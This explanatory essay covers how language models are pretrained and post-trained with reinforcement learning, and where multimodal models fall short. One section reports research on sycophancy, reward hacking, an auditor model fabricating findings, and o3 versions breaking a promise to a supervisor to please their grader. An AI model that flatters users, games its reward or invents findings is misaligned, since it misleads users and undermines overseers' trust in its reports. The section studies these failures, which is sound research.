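So the step from the original ChatGPT model to one that makes mathematical discoveries came with an increase from 37% to 47%. A model can learn arithmetic while its average loss barely changes. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model improves from giving the right answer a probability of 1% to giving it 90%. The loss on those tokens drops from 4.61 to 0.11, but the average over all tokens drops by only 0.00045. Getting slightly better at predicting commas can lower the average by the same amount.

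Two days later, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the OpenAI data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). It found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that this was a one-time catch-up rather than a lasting acceleration. On this account, OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and used two years of accumulated research at once. If the acceleration is lasting, the loss should keep falling at the faster rate in 2027, but if OpenAI was catching up, the fall should slow.

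There are also doubts about the measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that its test text is small. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the figures may not account for a change in how the models split text into tokens, which affects the loss because it is averaged per token. If one model splits "unbelievable" into three tokens with a loss of 1 each, and another treats it as a single token with a loss of 3, both have given the word the same probability, but the second model's loss per token is three times as high.

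A bigger limitation is that the loss leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. It hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, though GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss a good way to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, finds that among reasoning models with downloadable weights and the same loss, scores on an index that combines many tests still rose about half as fast as the best scores overall. In 2026, OpenAI's loss broke its trend while two such indexes did not. In December, METR proposed that this happened because models differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan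 Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

You can't work out what a model can do from its loss, even if you know the loss exactly. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said about OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

The training objective doesn't limit a model to the ability of the people who wrote the text. A table of boiling points contains measurements that its compiler could not have predicted, and a model that worked out enough chemistry to predict them would get a lower loss. But the objective rewards predicting what people wrote, whether or not it is true. On a web page that repeats the myth that we use only 10% of our brains, the best prediction after "we use only" is "10%". A good base model can also continue a page that debunks the myth, so the claim it produces depends on the text it is given.

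## What does reinforcement learning change?

A base model might not answer a question. Given "What is 17 + 25?", it may continue with "What is 18 + 26?", because sums like that on the web often appear in worksheets, followed by more sums.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave base models mathematics problems without worked examples to imitate. Many replies were badly formatted or made no sense, but when the researchers collected enough replies to the same problem, some contained correct solutions, even to hard competition questions. A base model can therefore have an ability that someone who asks once will rarely see. Post-training makes useful replies typical, but researchers disagree about whether it can also teach the model something new.

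### Learning from example answers

Developers usually start with *instruction tuning*, or supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example requests and responses with the same loss as in pretraining. After enough examples, the model is likely to follow a question with an answer, even if the question wasn't in the examples.

The collections are small. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on how it built its reasoning model, reports about 800,000 examples averaging about 5,400 tokens each. That is about 4.3 billion tokens, or one for every 3,400 the model processed in pretraining.

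A model trained this way copies the habits of the people who wrote its examples. People who write out a solution seldom mention doubting a step and going back to check it, so the model gets little practice at checking. Wang (2025), in *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning*, compares this to a chess program that learns only by predicting the moves of players rated below 2000. Predicting those moves might take a good deal of chess knowledge, but the program would also learn to play those players' blunders.

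### Learning from people's preferences

Most people can tell which of two condolence letters is better, even if they couldn't write either. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* uses this kind of judgement.

1. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a rater picks the better one.
2. Developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to give every answer a score, so that the gap between two scores predicts the rater's choice. In the usual formula, the chance that raters prefer the first answer is 1/(1 + e^−gap). A gap of 0 means 50%, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%.
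3. The language model then goes through reinforcement learning, with the reward model supplying the scores.

Developers use a reward model in place of human raters because training needs far more judgements than people could supply. They also subtract a penalty from the score when the language model's outputs differ too much from those of the original model, because a model trained only to raise its score can lose its fluency.

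Training on "human feedback" may involve few humans. To train R1's reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek had another of its language models compare pairs of answers. That model compared each pair four times, with the order shuffled because judges can favour an answer because of its position. DeepSeek kept only the 66,000 or so pairs with a clear winner, and balanced the lengths of winning and losing answers so that the reward model wouldn't learn to score long answers higher.

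### Learning from automatic checks

A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, so it needs neither a human rater nor a reward model. For R1, DeepSeek used about 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. A mathematics answer earned 1 if it matched the known answer and 0 if it didn't. For programs, the software ran hidden tests. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a short story is good. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to judge automatically whether a proof written in ordinary language is right, though software can check a proof written in Lean.

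### One update, worked by hand

Suppose a model is asked "What is 17 + 25?" and answers 42 with probability 0.6 and 32, the result of not carrying the 1, with probability 0.4. The reward is 1 for 42 and 0 for 32, so the average reward is 0.6. As in pretraining, the model computes the probabilities from scores. Scores of 0.405 for 42 and 0 for 32 give these probabilities, because e^0.405 is about 1.5, e^0 is 1, and 1.5/(1.5 + 1) is 0.6.

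The software works out which change in the scores would make the model's answer more likely, then multiplies that change by the reward. If 42 has a probability of 0.6, the software would make it more likely by raising its score by 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and lowering the score for 32 by 0.4.

| Answer drawn | How often | Reward | Push on the score for 42 | Push on the score for 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.6 | 1 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
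| 32 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.6 | +0.24 | −0.24 |

The average push is called the *expected policy gradient*, where "policy" means the model's way of choosing. For two answers it equals p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the right one. A step of size 1 raises the score for 42 to 0.645 and lowers the score for 32 to −0.24. The gap between the scores is now 0.885, so the probability of the right answer is 1/(1 + e^−0.885), or about 0.71. A second step raises it to about 0.79 and a third to about 0.84, with the gains shrinking as the model approaches certainty.

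If the software instead shows the model the text "42" as an example answer, the push on that answer's score is 0.4, compared with 0.24 from reinforcement, and one step raises its probability to 0.77. The difference is modest here because the model already gets the right answer more than half the time. If it gave 42 only once in a thousand tries, the push would be 0.999 from an example and 0.001 from reinforcement, because a reward can only strengthen an answer that the model has already produced.

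The software can't compute the average over all possible answers, so it draws a batch. DeepSeek draws 16 answers to each question, subtracts the batch's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the spread of the rewards. If 10 of the 16 are right, each right answer counts about +0.8 and each wrong one about −1.3, so the update also makes wrong answers less likely. In the toy case, subtracting the average leaves the expected push at 0.24 but makes the sampled push less noisy. If all 16 answers are wrong, they all get the same reward, so the question contributes nothing to the update.

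### DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released the reasoning model o1 in 2024 but kept its training methods largely secret. DeepSeek published the training methods for its own reasoning model in January 2025, and a researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) calls that model "quite influential".

DeepSeek built two models from the same base, which has 671 billion weights. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, without example answers. The model was instructed to write its reasoning and then its answer in separate marked sections. It was rewarded for correct answers and for keeping to this format, but not for the quality of its reasoning. It wrote about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 rounds, with 32 questions per round and 16 tries at each.

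The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. The model's answers also grew much longer, often to thousands of tokens, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" appeared five to seven times as often as at the start of training. In one algebra problem, the model stopped partway, wrote that it was having an "aha moment" and started again from the first line.

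DeepSeek describes this as self-evolution, though the engineers had some part in it. The word "wait" was almost absent early in training and became common only after about round 8,000. At round 8,200 the engineers doubled the maximum length of an answer, and both length and accuracy jumped. The base model was also a good starting point, because its training text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

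Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the work for *Nature*, raises a different doubt in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. The reward goes to every token of a successful answer, including tangents and dead ends, so the training can't favour the steps that mattered. The written reasoning clearly helps the model get the right answer, but it may not show how the model got there.

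R1-Zero was a poor assistant. It mixed Chinese and English in the same line of reasoning and was weak at writing. DeepSeek trained R1 by alternating between example answers and reinforcement learning, and published scores at each stage. In the table below, AlpacaEval is the share of answers that a judging model preferred to a rival model's, corrected for length.

| Model and training so far | AIME 2024 | Following instructions (IF-Eval) | AlpacaEval |
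|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero: automatic checks only | 77.9% | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| R1 after a few thousand example answers | 59.0% | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| R1 after adding automatic checks | 74.0% | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| R1 after 800,000 example answers | 78.1% | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| Finished R1, after adding checks and preference scores | 79.8% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

Each kind of training mostly improved R1 at what it rewarded. The first round of training with automatic checks raised R1's mathematics score by 15 points and barely changed how well it followed instructions. The final stage, which included preference scores, raised its AlpacaEval score by about 25 points and its mathematics score by less than two.

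The chatty, first-person tone of R1's reasoning came from the example answers. Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style, and a language model rewrote more in the same style. DeepSeek chose this style because users like it, and acknowledges that it may lead them to trust the model more than they should.

All this cost about $294,000 in chip time, not counting the base model. Other developers have since made written reasoning a standard feature. It also seems to help with images, since reasoning models lose less accuracy when a question comes as a picture instead of text, a drop called the modality gap.

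### Does it add abilities or bring them out?

Yue and colleagues tested this by giving each model many tries at every problem and counting a problem as solved if any try was right. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and after reinforcement learning it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. With one try per problem, the base model averages 2% and the trained model 45%. With 128 tries, the base model has a 92% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model averages only 50%.

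Real models followed this pattern on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems when given one try, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about nine points ahead after 128 tries. Lucky guesses explain little of this. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school-level problems that the models could solve, and found at least one valid solution from the base model for 24 of 25 problems. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, and may narrow the range of problems it can solve.

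Research on the internals of these models supports the same conclusion. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning changes a model's internal features only slightly, mostly in the last stages of the calculation and in formatting features. Adjusting those features directly recovered about 80% of the improvement from reinforcement learning.

The main reply is that the limit comes from the reward. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce a line about life and a box of chocolates, rewarding them only for the whole line. A model that produced the line 3.5% of the time before training reached 99.9%. One that started at 0.5% reached only 10%, and one that never produced it learned nothing, as we would expect from the toy update.

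The researchers then tried partial credit on one AIME problem. The model solved it in 3.9% of tries before training, and in 10.2% after training with an all-or-nothing reward. When a judging model instead gave credit for each of five steps towards the solution, the success rate rose to 92.2%. Some of the solutions combined steps in ways the researchers hadn't supplied.

This is good evidence that partial credit speeds up learning, but weaker evidence that it creates a new ability. A model that succeeds in 3.9% of tries has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 128, so by Yue and colleagues' measure it could already solve the problem. Whoever designs the five steps also has to know the solution. And when Clay and colleagues first trained a model to avoid the right answer until it never gave it, partial credit taught the model some of the steps, but its success rate on the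 final answer stayed at 0%.

Long training may matter more than any single reward scheme. Once a useful step becomes common, the model also tries steps that build on it, which it would almost never have reached before. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* cites work reporting that prolonged training widens the range of problems a model can solve. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 don't settle whether reinforcement learning does this, because the OpenAI model that began making them also had better pretraining. Either way, raising a model's success rate on a task from one in 50 to nine in ten makes it practical to use.

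### Flattery and pleasing the grader

Reinforcement learning improves whatever the score measures, which may differ from what the developers wanted. The most familiar result is *sycophancy*, where a model tells people what they want to hear.

A mild bias among raters is enough to make a model agree with users' mistakes. Suppose raters choose between an answer that corrects the user and one that agrees with the user's mistake, and they pick the agreeable one 60% of the time. The reward model will then score agreement about 0.41 higher, because e^0.41 is about 60/40. A model that copied the raters would agree with the mistake 60% of the time. Reinforcement learning instead pushes the model toward the higher score, limited only by a penalty for drifting from the original model. In Clay and colleagues' formula, the best compromise multiplies the model's original odds of agreeing by e^(gap/c),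 where the gap is the difference in scores and a smaller c means a weaker penalty. If the odds start even and c is 0.1, they become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the model endorses the mistake 98% of the time.

More training can also undo some of the harm. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that invented training methods to reduce common faults such as flattery and deception. The best methods reduced the faults they targeted and largely preserved the model's general ability.

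Models exploit other scores too. When DeepSeek trained a model too long against its helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while the trained model got worse at programming contests. The company therefore used preference scores only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 rounds. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) describes training a model to find hidden bad behaviour in other models. When rewarded for worrying findings, the model learned to manufacture them. Basing the reward on comparisons between pairs of investigations worked better, as long as some of the models under investigation had no hidden bad behaviour.

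These models needn't represent the grader at all, since training reinforces a trick that scores well whether or not the model connects it with a score. *Reward-seeking* is a stronger claim, that the model works out what its grader rewards and does that. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeker and a well-behaved model act alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for reward-seeking by changing what a model had learned about its grader. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents stating the reverse. They then gave both copies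 a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

Learning about the grader shifted the late version's behaviour by 78 points and the early version's by 16. The researchers put the information in training documents because a model might recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test. The trend was clear on average but varied between tasks, and these versions aren't the o3 that the public used. The effect may not hold for other models either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, before and after its training with automatic checks, and did not replicate the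 result.

One possible cause is variety in the training tasks. A trick for passing one kind of coding test earns reward only on those tests, while a habit of asking "what will the grader check?" can earn reward on every kind of task. The more kinds of task a model trains on, the more often training reinforces the habit relative to any single trick. *Physics of RL* shows this in a mathematical toy model. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) sets out a way to measure the training pressures that make a trait more common, which could be used to test arguments like this one. If the toy model is right, the varied tasks that developers add to make models more capable could also make the models more inclined to please the grader.

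### Is it still predicting the next word?

After reinforcement learning, the model still outputs a probability for every possible next token, and software still draws one. But during pretraining, those probabilities were estimates of what would come next in text that people had written. Reinforcement learning raised the toy model's probability of 42 from 0.6 to 0.71 without showing it any new text. The new number reflects which answer earned a reward, so it is no longer an estimate of how often 42 follows that question on the web.

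"It only predicts the next word" correctly describes the form of a model's output but leaves out what shaped it and what happens over a long answer. R1-Zero writes a step, identifies an error and starts again, one token at a time, because answers with that pattern were correct more often. The slogan is right about the starting point, since reinforcement learning can only work on replies the model produces, and pretraining largely determines those replies.

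A short explanation for a non-specialist might be: "After learning to continue text, the model studies examples of good answers. Then it writes many answers of its own, people or software score them, and training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. This is how it learns to work through a problem in writing and check its steps. It may also learn to flatter you, because people sometimes give good scores to answers that agree with them."

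## Do models trained on text do worse with pictures, the senses and physical tasks?

A fair way to test whether a model does worse with pictures is to give it the same question twice, once in words and once with pictures. Comparing its scores on a history exam and a set of clock faces doesn't settle much, because the clocks might be harder. If only the form of the question changes, a drop in accuracy (the modality gap) should come from the form.

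### The same question with pictures in it

Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *TokenSwap*, using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 school and university subjects. They replaced words for visible things with pictures, so a question might show some playing cards in place of the word "cards". The resulting 1,516 questions contained 6,946 pictures. All 42 models did worse with the pictures than with the original wording, by 19.6 points on average. Google's Gemini 3 Flash lost the least, 4.2 points, and InternVL2-8B, a small open model, lost the most, 47.4.

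Bad pictures could cause such a drop, so the researchers used another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to filter the questions in three steps:

1. It judged whether each picture could replace its word without changing the meaning of the sentence.
2. It answered each question as written, and again with the chosen words deleted. The researchers kept the question only if the first answer was right and the second was wrong, which is a sign that the words mattered.
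3. It described each picture in words, and the researchers put these descriptions where the pictures had been. They kept the question only if the model still got it right.

Two people then looked at 213 of the pictures and chose what each one showed from four options. They got 92% and 89% right, and their mistakes were mostly in specialised subjects such as virology.

Pictures also make the input longer, which might confuse a model. To check this, the researchers kept the original words and added blank white images of the same size. All nine models stayed within one point of their text scores. The researchers also replaced each word with an image of the written word. GPT-5.1 scored 98.0% on plain text, 97.6% with images of words, and 90.3% with pictures of things, so nearly all its loss came from having to recognise the things. Most of the loss also came at this step for six of the other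 eight models. The remaining two, both weak models, also had trouble with images of words. One of them, LLaVA-OV-7B, fell from 71.0% on plain text to 31.5%.

The size of the gap depends on how the test is built. When Hua and colleagues used GPT-5-mini for the second and third filtering steps, Gemini 3 Flash's gap grew from 4.2 to 7.7 points, although the ranking of nine models didn't change. Photographs from the web lowered accuracy by another 4.6 points compared with generated pictures, probably because photographs contain distracting details. A picture also never means exactly the same as a word, since "dog" covers every dog and a picture shows only one. The two people who identified pictures didn't sit the exam, so we can't tell how many points people would lose on it. A gap of four points might mostly reflect ambiguous pictures, but a gap of twenty is harder to explain that way.

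Reasoning models lost 10.1 points on average, compared with 25.5 for other models. Telling an ordinary model to work step by step doesn't have the same effect. It widened the gap by about three points for one version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL and narrowed it by about three for another. Models trained with ten times as much computation had a gap only about 2.8 points smaller.

### Reading a question correctly and then failing it

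If a model does badly on a maths problem in an image, it may have misread the problem. Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, separated misreading from other causes. They took 500 maths problems and gave each one to a model in three ways:

1. as ordinary text;
2. as an image of the same text, in black on white;
3. as the model's own transcription of that image, which it had written out in an earlier step.

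If misreading were the cause, the transcription would contain the mistakes, and accuracy would drop there too.

| Model | Text | Own transcription | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-1B | 45.1% | 44.7% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9% | 52.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.8% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.5% | 76.4% | 70.9% |

Accuracy on the transcriptions is about the same as on the original text, and in three cases slightly higher. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the loss from text to image splits into two parts:

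- text to transcription: 75.5 − 76.4 = −0.9 points, so reading cost nothing;
- transcription to image: 76.4 − 70.9 = 5.5 points, which it lost although it could read the problem.

The model has the mathematical ability and can copy out the problem, but it uses that ability less when the problem is given as an image. Lau and colleagues call this a *reasoning-access gap*.

They also report that 92% of Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong answers came on problems that it had transcribed correctly. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model transcribed 484 of the 500 problems correctly, so most of its errors would fall among those problems whatever caused them. It also fails about a quarter of the problems even when given them as text. The transcription test is better evidence. Misreading does hurt accuracy, since the model got 11 of the 16 misread problems wrong, compared with 133 of the other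 484.

Newer and larger models have the same problem. They do so well on the maths problems that there is little room for a gap, but the gap appears on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Maths, text | Maths, image | Science, text | Science, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.7% | 94.0% | 76.1% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 97.0% | 94.2% | 73.9% | 65.6% |
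| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 95.9% | 93.8% | 82.0% | 77.8% |

These figures have no transcription step, so misread symbols may account for part of the loss on the science questions.

The gap probably exists because text and images enter the model by different routes. Text tokens go straight into the language network. An image first passes through a separate network, the *vision encoder*, which turns it into lists of numbers. A small connecting network then adapts these lists for the language network. The lists can contain the content of a problem without triggering the calculations that the same problem would trigger as text.

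If so, training on the right examples should help. Lau and colleagues collected maths problems that a model solved as text but failed as images, and trained the model on the images. After InternVL3.5-1B was trained this way on example answers, its score on the image version of the 500 problems rose from 37.3% to 43.9%, close to its 45.1% on text. The main version of their method, which uses reinforcement learning, also improved scores on geometry diagrams, charts and spatial questions about people's homes, even though the training images contained only text.

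Hua and colleagues therefore found a different gap from the one Lau and colleagues found. GPT-5.1 handled images of words almost perfectly and lost its points on pictures of things, while Qwen3-VL-8B lost points on images of words even though it could read them. A model can lose accuracy in both ways on the same question, for example when a physics problem comes with a diagram.

### Seeing without words

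Both of those tests start from text, so their tasks suit words, but many visual tasks don't. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) has 388 questions that need little language or knowledge, drawing on books for children under 12 and tests of visual development. A typical question is which piece fits a hole, where one line in a tangle ends, or how many blocks are in a stack when some are hidden.

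On a visual test by Chen and colleagues, sixteen adults with degrees scored 94.1%, and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%. GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. The adults counted every stack of blocks correctly, while the best model got 20.5% right. The researchers also gave 20 of the questions to 80 children aged three, six, ten and twelve. Most models did worse than the average three-year-old, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview was about 20 points behind the six-year-olds. The comparison with particular ages is rough because the children all came from one school and answered so few questions.

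The researchers blame what they call the *verbalization bottleneck*, in which the model turns the picture into something like a description and reasons from that. The description can capture a red car on a road but not the exact curve of a line. In one puzzle, tangled lines connect a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three bins. Gemini wrote that the cup's line went left, down the side, along the bottom and up to the green bin. The line actually led to the blue bin, but Gemini had switched to another line at a crossing.

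This explanation fits the results when the researchers trained a small Qwen model on 1,400 similar puzzles using reinforcement learning. Its overall score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, with gains on shapes, patterns and spatial questions, but its score on following lines fell from 10.8% to 9.6%. Writing out more reasoning presumably can't help much with a task that is hard to put into words.

Evidence from image generators suggests that words aren't the only obstacle. If they were, a program that answers by drawing on the picture should do better. Chen and colleagues tried three such programs on 280 of the puzzles, adapted for drawing. The best scored 18.3%, and none of them solved a single maze. These results aren't directly comparable with the language models' scores, but they suggest that the image generators also fail to take in the picture accurately.

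Scores have since risen quickly without the new designs that Chen and colleagues thought progress might require. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, reports 65.7% for Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026. Qwen3.6-27B, which has the same number of weights, scored 28.9%. When Qwen3.8-27B could also run code, it reached 85.6%, less than nine points below the adults. With code, a model can, for example, enlarge part of the picture or compare two shapes pixel by pixel.

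It's less clear that the new model sees better in general. On other visual tests in the same list, the step from Qwen3.6-27B to Qwen3.8-27B was small:

| Test | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| BabyVision, without code | 28.9% | 65.7% |
| Scientific charts (CharXiv) | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| Everyday photographs (RealWorldQA) | 84.1% | 85.9% |
| Questions about physical scenes (ERQA) | 62.5% | 65.5% |

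Alibaba's model gained 37 points on BabyVision but only two to five on the other tests, which suggests that Alibaba trained it on similar puzzles. The other tests had less room for improvement, but ERQA still had plenty. Either way, models can learn to solve these children's puzzles. The same page lists Claude Opus 4.6 at only 12.6% on BabyVision, so a model can be near the top on other work and still do very badly on these puzzles.

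### Clocks again

ClockBench has a similar history, with the best score rising about fivefold in a year. Besides telling the time, models have to notice when a clock shows an impossible time, add hours, turn a hand by a given angle and convert to another time zone.

A model's skill with words predicts little about how well it does on these tasks. According to *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time* (Agarwal, 2026), GPT-5.4 High was the best clock reader in Stanford's AI Index and Claude Opus 4.6 was the worst. Yet Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the smallest drops in Hua and colleagues' test, losing only 5.7 points.

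Reasoning doesn't reliably help either. On an older ClockBench leaderboard, the plain version of Qwen3-VL 235B scored 39.4% and the reasoning version 14.4%. GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8% and GPT-5 High, which reasons at length, 11.1%. A model that misreads the angle of a clock hand can still give the wrong time however long it reasons. Hua and colleagues found the opposite, probably because their questions require knowledge and argument once the model has recognised the pictures, while reading a clock depends on seeing it accurately.

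synthsentience, in *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks*, offers a more specific cause. Models read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip touches the labels, but accuracy collapses when the tip stops short and the model has to extend the line in its head, so to speak. That would explain why the short hour hand causes more trouble than the minute hand, and it should apply to speedometers and compasses too. This comes from a blog, and I'd want to see it repeated on newer models, but it is easy to check with a drawing program.

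### Is it really about distance from text?

The drop in accuracy with pictures could have causes that have little to do with text as such, including the mix of training data. When Hua and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B further on text alone, the gap between its accuracy on plain text and with pictures grew from 23.2 to 26.8 points. When they used the same examples with some words swapped for pictures, the gap shrank to 16.7 points, and accuracy on plain text held up. They used only about 117,000 examples, far fewer than in a pretraining collection. InternVL3-8B's gap also shrank, from 30.3 to 23.0 points. So part of the gap reflects how rarely models are trained on pictures mixed with words, and developers can change that.

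Another possible cause is the design of the vision component. A vision encoder that drops fine detail would explain failures on near-identical shapes, and a poor connection between the encoder and the language network would explain Lau and colleagues' results. The Qwen scores suggest that more training can make up for some of this, but it can't recover detail that the encoder has dropped.

Some tests also measure sight poorly, and can make a model's vision look better or worse than it is. Gemini 3 Pro scores 92.8% on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images, but Chen and colleagues cite a study in which models got 42.9% on MMMU without seeing the images. GPT-4o scored only 5% on ClockBench, which uses harder pictures, but The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* notes that it had scored 54.8% on an earlier test of dials, clocks and gauges.

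There may not be a single modality gap. Hua and colleagues compared their results with those of SEAM, a test that presents chess positions, molecules, music and networks both as symbols and as images. Among the eight models evaluated on both tests, those with higher text scores on one tended to have higher text scores on the other, and the same was true of image scores. But the gap between a model's text and image scores on one test was unrelated to its gap on the other (the correlation was −0.03). Eight models is a small sample, but the result suggests that a model that does well with photographs may still do poorly with chess diagrams.

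This evidence weakens the simple version of the intuition. Models do lose accuracy when content moves from words to pictures, but the loss varies widely between models and kinds of picture, and targeted training reduces it. Progress on games has been faster. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games.

### Physical tasks

Physical tasks require the machine to act, which none of these tests does. ERQA, where Qwen3.8-27B scores 65.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 scores 40.8%, consists of questions about physical scenes. A model could answer all of them correctly and still drop a cup, because lifting one takes the right amount of force and a grip that changes as the cup starts to slip. People rarely write such things down, so a model can learn little about them from text.

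Video contains more of this information. Stanford HAI describes tests of Veo 3, Google DeepMind's video generator, on more than 18,000 generated videos. Veo 3 could imitate the way things float and solve mazes without being trained for either task. However, a video of a floating cork only has to look right, while a robot's hand also has to get the forces right. Scores on questions and videos are therefore weak evidence about how often a robot would succeed in a real kitchen.

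### What models know about the senses

Researchers can also compare a model's grasp of words with people's, using large sets of human ratings that psychologists have collected. The Glasgow norms cover 5,500 words on nine scales, including how pleasant or exciting a word is. The Lancaster norms cover about 40,000 words and record how strongly people connect each word with each sense and with movements of parts of the body.

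In a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Xu and colleagues had language models rate words on the same scales that people had used. The models agreed closely with people on features that don't involve the senses, less on sensory features, and least on movement. Models that had also trained on images did better on the visual scales, which suggests that the lack of sensory experience is part of the cause. A model can learn from text that lemons are sour and that kicking involves the foot, but it seems to learn the finer differences between words less well.

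*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) looked at abstract words such as "justice", "theory" and "availability". People link even these words to experience. "Art" might bring to mind a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. The researchers repeated three psychology experiments with 21 models.

In the first experiment, each model listed four things it associated with each of 293 abstract nouns. Another model sorted the answers into four groups: the senses and movement, feelings and inner states, social life, and links to other words. For every noun, the researchers calculated the share of answers in each group and compared these shares with those from people's answers. A correlation of 1 means that the model's shares rose and fell from word to word exactly as people's did, and 0 means no relation.

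| Experiment | Best model | Two groups of people |
|---|---|---|
| Listing, 293 abstract nouns | 0.38 | about 0.97 |
| Listing, 235 abstract words | 0.37 | about 0.92 |
| Rating, 751 nouns on 14 scales | 0.76 | about 0.87 |

The models gave too many word associations and too few feelings. They resembled one another more than they resembled people, and larger models were no closer to people than smaller ones. Part of the mismatch in the first experiment could come from translation, because the original study used German words, but the second experiment used different words and groups and had almost the same result. Sorting errors don't explain the mismatch either. When two of the researchers sorted three models' answers by hand, the average correlation moved by about 0.01.

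In the rating experiment, the models scored each noun from 1 to 7 on scales such as colour, taste, emotion and morality. The larger models came much closer to people here, though they still did worse on the sensory scales, as Xu and colleagues had found. For the 93 words used in both kinds of task, the models reached 78% of the human level when rating and 32% when listing. They can evidently connect "justice" with feelings when asked about feelings, but seldom mention feelings unprompted.

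Chlapanis and colleagues suggest that text-based training may never close the listing gap. But in their results, base models were moderately closer to people than the finished assistants were, so post-training, which rewards tidy, informative answers, probably accounts for some of the gap. A list of what comes to mind reflects style of answering as well as knowledge, so the weak sensory ratings are more direct evidence that the models lack some knowledge.

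### Can text alone give words their meaning?

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller make a well-known argument that a model trained only on text can't learn meaning, which is a deeper problem than missing detail. They use *form* for the marks and sounds of a language, and *meaning* for the relation between those forms and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends to communicate. They argue that the model can't learn this relation because its training data contains only the forms and not what they relate to.

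They illustrate this with a story. Two people are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which, and one day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. Small talk goes well. Then a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to fight it off with some sticks. The octopus has no idea what a bear or a stick is, so it can't help.

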